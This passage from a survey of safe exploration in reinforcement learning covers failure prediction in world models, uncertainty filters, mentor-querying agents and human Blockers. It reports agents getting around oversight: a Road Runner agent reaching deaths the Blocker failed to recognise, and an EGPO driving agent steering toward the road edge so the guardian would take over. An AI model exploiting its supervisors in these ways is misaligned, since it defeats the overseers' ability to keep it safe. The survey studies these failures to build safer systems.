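Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias on a physical robot arm moving a cup. They adapted a world model to the scene using only successful demonstrations, then compared its predicted images with recordings of both outcomes. For 65 of 71 real failures, the predictions looked more like success than failure. This measure probably overstates the bias. In a smaller test on 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8.

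*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one robot dataset still generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object or drifting away after touching it. The model may have learned about such events in its earlier training. To avoid accidents, an agent must also predict which actions will cause a failure, which is harder than generating a believable one.

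### How varied the human runs must be

A simulator's training data should include different actions in similar situations, as well as many different places. Xu and colleagues prove that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes perfectly. Such a model could predict that a robot will keep hold of a cup whether its gripper stays closed or opens, because nobody ever opened the gripper at that point. A skilled demonstrator who always takes the right action produces this kind of data.

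Rahtz and colleagues instead asked contractors to visit the edges and the middle of the environment, look at objects from many angles, and sometimes leave apples uneaten. The program randomly varied how far each key press moved the agent, so that the simulator's training data would include a range of speeds. Some contractors still stood idle or walked in straight lines, and the researchers checked the recordings for this.

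Rahtz and colleagues also trained simulators on between 1,000 and 100,000 runs of random actions. Prediction errors fell smoothly as the data grew, but improvement seemed to level off at around 100,000 runs, which they attribute mainly to the design of their network. The reward model needed much less data and improved little after about 250 labelled clips. These figures apply to a small arena that almost anyone can explore safely. For helicopter aerobatics, they expect that pilots would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres themselves, and few people could do so.

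Xu and colleagues deliberately added the missing actions. They replayed successful demonstrations on the real arm up to some point, then changed what followed, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the cup early. They then retrained the model on the results. In tests on new demonstrations, the retrained model predicted success-like outcomes for 10 of 30 failed actions, down from 27 of 30 before.

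The retraining used 90 failed runs on the physical robot. In a separate comparison, the model still predicted success for all 15 failures tested after only 24 altered runs that had succeeded were added, so varied safe runs were not enough in this case. Like staging collisions, retraining on failed runs is practical only when the failures do no lasting harm.

A model can also become too pessimistic. In one set of simulated tasks, the model rated 30% of failures as likely successes after the repair, down from 80%, but it also rated 38% of successes as likely failures, up from 31%. Better predictions did not reliably improve control. In another simulator, one version of the retraining reduced a robot's successful drawer openings from 28 in 30 attempts to 17.

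### Treating unreliable predictions as dangerous

Even if a simulator cannot predict an accident, it may be possible to detect that its prediction is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. For a drive into that area, the learned simulator predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

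UNISafe measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks, as SOOPER does. It uses held-out recordings to set a threshold that familiar actions should rarely exceed. A safety filter then treats anything above the threshold as a failure. When the robot's next action would make a failure hard to avoid, a backup policy takes over.

In a simple driving test, this worked with no examples of failure. After training on 1,000 safe runs, the filter distinguished safe from unsafe states with 94% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. A simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack was more difficult. The training runs came from software, not people, and the researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

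| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Learned from successful runs, with uncertainty | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Learned from successes and failures, without uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Learned from successes and failures, with uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Using uncertainty partly compensated for the lack of failure examples, but the arm still failed in more than a quarter of attempts. Combining uncertainty with real examples of failure worked better, though one attempt in five still failed. Seo and colleagues also warn that a model can be wrong about situations it has seen before, and this method would not flag those errors.

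A test of UNISafe on a physical arm playing Jenga used 720 recorded runs, including 90 failures. In replays of 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that did not account for uncertainty.

### Learning from takeovers

An agent can also learn from a person taking control just before an accident. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on a physical robot hand with 16 joints to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step. The operator intervened only when the hand was about to drop an object or leave its permitted workspace. The agent received a penalty for actions that made a takeover likely.

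In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar system without a world model. The resulting policy succeeded in 19 of 20 unassisted trials, compared with 15 of 20 for the other system. Success rates in the other four tasks were also higher, by about 17 to 30 percentage points. Each result came from a single training run with the same operator, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

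Yin and colleagues measured takeovers and final success, not damage during training. Fewer takeovers probably mean fewer dangerous moments under their fixed rule, but they could also mean that the operator missed some. The world model predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot replace real practice, and the hand still had to explore on the physical robot with a person ready to take over.

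## Asking a human mentor before entering unknown situations

The operator of Yin and colleagues' robot hand had to watch for trouble and decide when to take over. With a *mentor*, the agent makes that decision. It acts alone when it is confident and hands control to a human, or a model of one, when it is unsure. The mentor therefore does the risky exploring throughout training, and the designer hopes requests for help become rare.

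The theory of mentors deals with worlds that contain traps and never reset the agent. It begins with a proof that an agent exploring such a world alone should expect disaster.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that must cope with any environment a computer could simulate, including ones where the next event depends on the whole history. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment ν and with probability 1,

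$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right]=0 .$$

Here h_{<t} is the history before step t. V^π is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on, scaled between 0 and 1, and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from there. An agent can meet this standard even in a trap. It is the lenient kind of standard that Plaut and colleagues criticise.

According to the theorem, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually either experience the event or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues use the word "incapacitated" because a capable robot that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

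The proof needs two assumptions. The agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that earns close to the maximum reward forever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan, such as driving off a ledge, nine times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the tenth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum.
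3. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world, it passes up a perfect score forever.
4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the starting assumption. It must keep retrying every plan for as long as the opportunity recurs.
5. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero.

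If ε is 0.001, an agent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts. A weaker definition, which requires the agent to be near-optimal only on average over time, leads to almost the same conclusion.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and an agent might do years of useful work first. It also applies only to agents that must eventually become optimal in every environment. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so by that standard he still risks missing an enormous opportunity.

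An agent that simply maximises expected reward can stop exploring in the same way. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should try it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stick to the safe action. It may miss a better reward, but it also avoids any other effects the second action might have.

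### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent aim to match a mentor, because being optimal everywhere is too dangerous a goal. Their agent, Mentee, has beliefs about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs, and it explores only by letting the mentor choose the action.

When deciding whether to hand over control, Mentee considers lessons of every possible length m. It gives each length the score

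$$q_m=\frac1m\sum_{k<m}\min(1,\ \eta V_{m,k}/m),$$

where V_{m,k} is the amount of information that it expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps. The constant η controls how readily it asks. The probability of handing over control is a weighted average of these scores, with a weight of 1/(m(m+1)) for length m. The weights begin 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, so short lessons count most. They add up to 1, so if every length had a score of 1, Mentee would certainly ask.

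Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of their agent, Mentee, asking the mentor falls to zero, though they do not say how fast. It falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor doesn't have to be skilled, but Mentee's beliefs must give some weight to the true world and to the mentor's true policy.

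The guarantee covers only the safety of exploration. Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee could generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it believes is best. This gap is serious because an agent acting on a mistaken belief can fall off a ledge as easily as one that is exploring.

In one experiment, a simplified Mentee explored a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor was a program that was given the trap locations, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, which didn't seek rewards, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. Few human mentors would have such complete information about the traps.

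### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to close the gap by making the agent cautious when it acts alone. The agent ranks its possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they account for more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}),$$

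where M is the set of models it has kept. In other words, it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose the agent gives one model a probability of 60%, a second 37% and a third 3%. A shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while the usual route is worth 0.5 under both. With β at 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, it considers the first two and takes the usual route.

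The agent randomly samples a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help if this figure exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. As with Mentee, requests become vanishingly rare, though at an unspecified rate, and the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor.

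The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For an event E that is not too hard to compute, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true world. The constant c_E compares this with its initial probability for a "doomed" version of the world, which is identical except that all rewards stop once E happens. Until E happens, the agent's experience is the same in both versions, so it can never rule out the doomed one in favour of the true one. If β is high enough that the agent still considers the doomed version, every plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

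Nobody has to list the possible catastrophes in advance, but the agent must be extremely cautious. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, 99% confidence requires β to be at least 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period first, which would raise the agent's confidence in the true world and so allow a lower β. An agent this cautious would also avoid harmless novelties, and might leave a drawer shut until the mentor had opened one.

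Cohen and Hutter found that an agent can be distinguished from its mentor no matter how pessimistic it is. In their example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only 0.5. However high the agent's level of pessimism, β, is set, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing whether the coin is fair would eventually become 99% sure that it is not, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

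The safety guarantee allows this, even though the observer's conclusion is an unprecedented event, because the guarantee exempts events that the mentor triggers. With β close to 1, the agent's choices bring the observer near the conclusion, and one of the mentor's flips then usually triggers it. A mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone might therefore cause one after the agent has created the conditions for it.

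### Learning what is safe from what an advisor would do

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent learns more from each answer because it can rely on assumptions about the advisor's behavior. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", which means that in every state the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes a best long-term action with probability greater than ε.

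The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, plans as if that hypothesis were true, and sticks with it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor.

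Suppose the agent wants to turn left, but under one remaining hypothesis there is a pit on that side. A sane advisor who knew of a pit would never turn left, so the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. If the advisor turns left, the agent can rule out the pit and turn left on its own from then on. If the advisor keeps turning right, the pit becomes more likely. With ε at 0.01, the agent may have to delegate about 100 times before it sees the best action.

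This agent can do much better than its advisor. For example, if a problem has no traps, an advisor who acts completely at random still counts as sane, but the agent approaches the best possible performance. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the start, so regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap early.

Kosoy also gives rates for how regret and delegation change with the agent's planning horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on average regret halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles, so the share of decisions that need an advisor falls about eightfold. That decline is fast by the standards of this literature.

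The main restriction is that the states, actions and hypotheses must all be finite, and one of the hypotheses must be true. The bound on regret grows roughly with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes it about 1,000 times larger. The agent permanently drops hypotheses that become too unlikely. If it drops the true one by bad luck, it may mistake a trap for a safe action. Kosoy's bound includes this small risk.

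### Asking when a state looks unfamiliar

Robots with cameras almost never see exactly the same state twice, so a finite list of states is of little use to them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace detailed beliefs about the world with a measure of similarity between situations. The agent receives a series of inputs x_t, which are points described by n numbers. For each one, it chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. Its payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its regret is

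$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. Most learning theory would accept a small average loss per step, but small risks of catastrophe add up. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps with a request also approaches zero.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in life you see whether a crash happened and not how likely it was. It relies instead on an assumption called *local generalisation*:

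$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, taking it in a nearby situation x is almost as safe as asking again. If L is 1 and the two situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the old answer adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

Even with this assumption, the problem is unsolvable in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if requests become rare, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the correct action in another.

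Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, with L again equal to 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is around 0.001%.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Technically, the set of policies that the mentor might be following must have a finite *VC dimension* or *Littlestone dimension*, which are measures of how many arbitrary patterns the set can fit. (With the VC dimension, the inputs must also not be concentrated too heavily in a few places.) The algorithm then works as follows:

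1. The agent gives every candidate policy a weight.
2. At random intervals, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of the policies that disagreed.
3. At other times, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
4. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even this one is too different, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
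5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, while the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. For example, if the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each adds at most 0.001% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 1%.

This agent only tries to survive, which a robot could do by standing still if its mentor did the same. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and ordinary rewards. They measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. Both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help fall to zero.

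In the survival problem, the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and a single run satisfies the guarantee for every permitted definition of catastrophe. For their proof, Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a definition based on which states an action leads to. An agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense must end up in much the same states as its mentor, and so has similar opportunities to earn reward.

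### How slowly the requests fade

Asking less often in the long run is useful only if the drop happens within the robot's lifetime. In the 2024 result, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. The 2025 algorithm improves this to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many times longer the agent must run to halve the share, ignoring logarithms.

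| Numbers describing the state | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 7, such as the joint angles of an arm | About 1 billion | 65,536 |
| 32, as in the compressed images of LS3 | About 10^39 | About 7 × 10^19 |

These are worst-case bounds, and a robot whose states stay close to a few familiar paths could become self-sufficient much sooner. Still, the theory guarantees very little reduction in the mentor's work for a machine that sees through a camera. Kosoy's faster rate avoids this problem only by assuming few states and hypotheses.

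### Which of these agents could run

Mentee and the pessimistic agent have the strongest guarantees in unknown environments, but they are also the hardest to build because they must update their beliefs over a vast, possibly infinite, set of world models. Cohen and Hutter say that their pessimistic agent is tractable only when this set is very simple. The proofs show that such behaviour is logically possible, but practical agents will need good approximations. The grid experiment used one such approximation, in which the agent knew from the start that every square was empty, a wall, a reward dispenser or a trap.

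Kosoy's algorithm is explicit and could run on a small problem if someone has written down the hypotheses. The designer has to set its parameters for a particular discount factor and choose different ones for a longer horizon.

The 2024 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues is also explicit, and needs only a way to measure how similar two situations are. But it keeps a weight for every candidate policy. For 1,000 steps, one-dimensional inputs and a VC dimension of 5, their upper bound on the number of candidates exceeds 10^18. They do not establish whether a faster version exists.

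Simpler problems allow more practical methods. *MixUCB* (Su and colleagues, 2025) is a contextual bandit algorithm that consults a human when it is uncertain. In a contextual bandit problem, each decision is a single step that doesn't affect which case comes next. Asking for help can prevent a bad decision, but there are no traps to fall into. Even excellent bandit results would therefore be weak evidence about a robot whose next state depends on its last action.

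### What the mentor has to get right

All four approaches depend on the mentor being safe, and they fail in different ways when the mentor makes a mistake. If a mentor makes a fatal error once in 100,000 decisions and receives 20,000 requests, the chance of at least one fatal error is about 18%. Plaut and colleagues' measure of regret would not include this risk, because it covers only how much worse the agent does than its mentor. They argue that it may be better to abandon an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

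The robot can also learn the wrong lesson from a mentor's error that it survives. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the mentor has caused a spill, the agent has a precedent and the guarantee no longer covers spills. Kosoy's agent could go further and conclude that the action that caused the spill is safe, because it treats the advisor's willingness to take an action as proof of safety.

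The mentor must also be able to act wherever the agent is. Kosoy requires the advisor to behave sanely in every state, including states that the advisor would never have entered. A driving instructor, for example, may not know how to recover from a skid that only a learner would cause. In the theory, the agent can also wait for an answer before anything else happens, which is unrealistic for a machine as fast as SOOPER's race car.

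Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's advice to carry over to similar states, a property called local generalisation. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, however, size alone is the wrong measure of similarity. The agent doesn't have to know the right measure in full, but it does need a reliable way to detect unfamiliar states. Without local generalisation, they note, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

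A mentor who acts on request does not have to recognise danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, because it would not occur to them, and yet fail to see the danger when an agent begins it. But Cohen and colleagues think that where people can reliably spot risky actions as they arise, blocking those actions is a better solution than their own agent, because it leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour alone.

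## Human intervention during training in simulation

A person who can recognise danger as it arises doesn't have to wait for the agent to ask for help, but does have to watch everything it does. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used video games to test whether a few hours of watching could protect an agent for the rest of its training. Later studies used grid worlds and simulated drones and cars.

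### Blocking actions in three video games

The method works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. A person looks at the game and either allows the action or replaces it with a safe one.
2. If the person blocks the action, the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The program records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
3. After about four and a half hours, the game pauses. A neural network called the *Blocker* learns to predict the person's decisions from the game image and the proposed action.
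4. The Blocker replaces the person and continues to check every action for as long as the agent runs.

Two of the researchers oversaw the first period, when the game ran in slow motion. It then ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers made the Blocker very cautious. If it blocked so much that the agent could not learn, they could relax it gradually.

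Losing an Atari game causes no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

An overseer could prevent all of these accidents with one well-chosen action just beforehand. Many other accidents are harder to prevent. A player who loses a point in Pong, for example, may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. The experiments therefore tested whether a person and a Blocker could recognise immediate danger, but not whether they could foresee danger well in advance.

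Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but that would still mean about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on. These agents had different designs, and the researchers had previously rewarded one of them for entering the forbidden zone. A designer might therefore need human oversight only once and then reuse the Blocker for other agents, at least when the danger is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of a screen.

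### Why penalties alone failed

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were free to cause them once the human had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth causing. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to reach zero in any of the games. The comparison is weaker in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm capped every reward and penalty at a size of 1.

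To find out why, the researchers studied an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker's protection. They counted how often it still tried to enter the forbidden zone. The table gives the average number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | While still learning | With learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
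| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent made even more attempts when it always chose its most probable action, so random choices do not explain the relapses. The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge as it trains on new experience. Once an agent learns to avoid a danger, its new experience includes few examples of that danger. The probability that this agent would choose a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 30%.

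If an agent without a Blocker forgot how to avoid a catastrophe, it would have to cause another one to learn to avoid it again. A safe record at one point in training is therefore weak evidence that an agent will remain safe if it continues to learn, so the Blocker never stops checking its actions.

### Deaths that the Blocker missed

The agent was harder to protect in Road Runner because it could benefit from dying. If it died at the right moment on the first level, it could replay part of that level, where it earned more points than on the unfamiliar second level.

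An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another way, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to recognise the danger, presumably because this position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

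The agent tried many actions, and the ones that passed the Blocker and earned more points became more common. Reinforcement learning therefore reinforces actions that the Blocker wrongly allows whenever they earn more points, even if the agent has no information about the Blocker. A test on the person's recorded decisions can miss this problem because of distribution shift: the agent's later actions can differ from the ones the person judged.

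The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few human errors had therefore caused many deaths, and the researchers could find them only because a death in a video game does not end the experiment. They suggest bringing the person back periodically as the agent's behaviour changes, though this adds labour.

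### Why a cautious learner is slower to protect

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here t_human is the time needed to judge one observation, and N_cat is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, so

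$$C=0.8\times166\times120\approx 16{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little over four hours.

Only an unskilled agent produces examples this quickly. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If an agent avoided the zone this well from the start, the person would have to watch for 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days. Even at a tenth of a second per judgement, which the researchers consider faster than a human can manage, it would take 14 days.

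A Blocker needs examples of the learner's mistakes, so a safer learner makes it harder to train, just as careful demonstrations leave a violation predictor with too few examples. This makes it harder to combine a Blocker with demonstrations or cautious exploration. A learner that picks up the task quickly can cause the same problem, because it soon stops making those mistakes.

The researchers encountered this problem in Space Invaders. The agent begins on the left of the screen, and after the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The person therefore had little chance to show that shooting those was also forbidden. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

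This lowers ρ by bringing the agent closer to danger. Saunders and colleagues also suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. But both approaches make the person's job riskier. If an overseer misses one in 1,000 dangerous attempts, the chance of missing at least one in 120 attempts is about 11%. On a physical machine, any miss could cause the catastrophe the method is supposed to prevent.

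Another suggestion is to let the person rest while the agent is far from danger. The program that calls the person back must then detect every new kind of danger, so it has to be nearly as reliable as the Blocker.

An agent may also take a long time to encounter some dangers. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, it might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising the agent over those frames would take at least a year, and conclude that their method would not scale to such games in its original form.

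### Planning ahead to reduce the watching

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to train a Blocker with less human time. Their agent first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and uses it to replan at every step, as LS3 does. After 200 episodes, the successful runs provide a starting policy for ordinary reinforcement learning, which continues for another 1,000 episodes.

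A person blocks dangerous actions for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker then takes over. The researchers compared this with an agent that learned without a model but also had a Blocker. They used two small grid worlds and counted every entry into fire or water during training:

| | Grid with fire | Island surrounded by water |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model or Blocker | 162 | 188 |
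| Without a model, with a Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| With a model, without a Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| With a model and a Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination clearly worked better than either part alone. But the researchers deliberately used Blockers that were not yet fully accurate, so that the methods would produce different results. The results therefore do not show how far each method could reduce catastrophes with more training.

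Prakash and colleagues also tested the island Blockers separately, after between 500 and 2,000 steps of human oversight. Blockers trained on data from the planning agent had an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 69% for the others. According to the reported figures, their Blocker caught 98% of dangerous actions on average and the other caught 98.5%, although they say theirs caught a larger share. The main benefit was fewer false alarms, which makes it easier for the agent to learn but does not prevent more accidents.

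The planning agent may have supplied better examples because it explored more randomly. That would fit the labour formula, since a less predictable agent gets into danger more often while the person is watching. The experiment is still weak evidence about complex tasks. The first grid has only 16 squares and four possible moves, so the person has at most 64 combinations to judge and could see each one many times in 1,000 steps.

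### Demonstrations, then interventions, on a simulated drone

A person can also teach the agent to recover from mistakes, not just block them. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform. A person first landed the drone several times, and the agent learned to imitate those flights. The agent then flew while the person watched and took over with a joystick whenever the drone went wrong. The program immediately added these corrections to the training data.

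Four people took part. Each trained agents with demonstrations only, interventions only, or half of each. After 20 episodes, the results were:

- Agents trained with both methods landed successfully in 90% of tests, compared with 76% for those trained with demonstrations only.
- They used about 1,575 recorded human actions, which is 38% fewer. At the drone's rate of 10.5 actions per second, this is roughly two and a half minutes of human control instead of four.
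- Agents trained with interventions only did worst, because they began with random behaviour and took longer to become stable.

As in García and Fernández's helicopter experiment, the corrections were more useful than extra demonstrations because they began in states the agent had reached through its own mistakes. The result is encouraging, but four participants are too few for a precise estimate. Goecks and colleagues also did not count crashes during training, so the experiment does not show whether the participants intervened in time.

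This approach avoids the cost of training a Blocker, but the researchers acknowledge that a human must supervise the drone at all times.

An agent trained this way still only imitates its pilot. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, added a reinforcement learning stage so that it could improve further. Apart from terms that limit the size of the networks' weights, the agent minimises

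$$L=\tfrac{\lambda_{1}}{2}\left(\pi(s_E)-a_E\right)^2-\lambda_{2}\,Q(s,\pi(s))+\tfrac{\lambda_{3}}{2}\left(r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\right)^2 .$$

The first term keeps the policy's action close to the human's action a_E in a recorded state s_E. The second favours actions to which the critic assigns high values, and the third corrects the critic's predictions. The three weights λ balance these terms. The agent trains first on human data, then on batches made up of 25% human data and 75% data from the agent itself.

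The imitation term was essential. In a simulated lunar landing task, the complete method earned an average reward of 262 during training. Without the imitation term, the average was −106, and performance repeatedly collapsed. Behaviour cloning followed by a standard reinforcement learning method averaged −57, slightly worse than the −49 for behaviour cloning alone. The complete method also learned to land the drone in gusty wind.

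A person could also intervene during this stage, and the program would add the corrections to the human data. However, the experiments do not report any such interventions, and they measured reward instead of accidents. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) presents demonstration, intervention and reinforcement learning as successive stages of one cycle. The two earlier studies provide evidence for the stages separately, but they do not show that an agent can complete the whole cycle without crashing.

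### A trained policy as the driving instructor

Researchers have tested both software and people as supervisors in simulated driving. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) began with software in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Their method, EGPO, gives the agent a guardian that has already learned to drive. The guardian allows an action if its own policy would choose that action with a probability of at least η. Otherwise, it takes over.

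When the guardian takes over, the agent's critic lowers the value of the action the agent would have taken and raises the value of the guardian's action. The agent is also trained to keep the number of takeovers below a limit, and it still receives an ordinary reward for progress along the road.

Without the limit on takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. This was an effective way to earn reward during training, because the guardian took over and drove well. When the researchers tested the agent alone, it never reached its destination. An agent can therefore do very well in training by learning to depend on its supervisor.

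With the limit in place, the agent trained for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, and its average number of collisions per episode stayed close to zero. On new roads without the guardian, it reached its destination in 85% of tests, about as often as the guardian did. It had 0.56 collisions per episode, compared with 1.26 for the guardian. This suggests that an agent can become safer than its teacher, although the guardian was far from a perfect driver.

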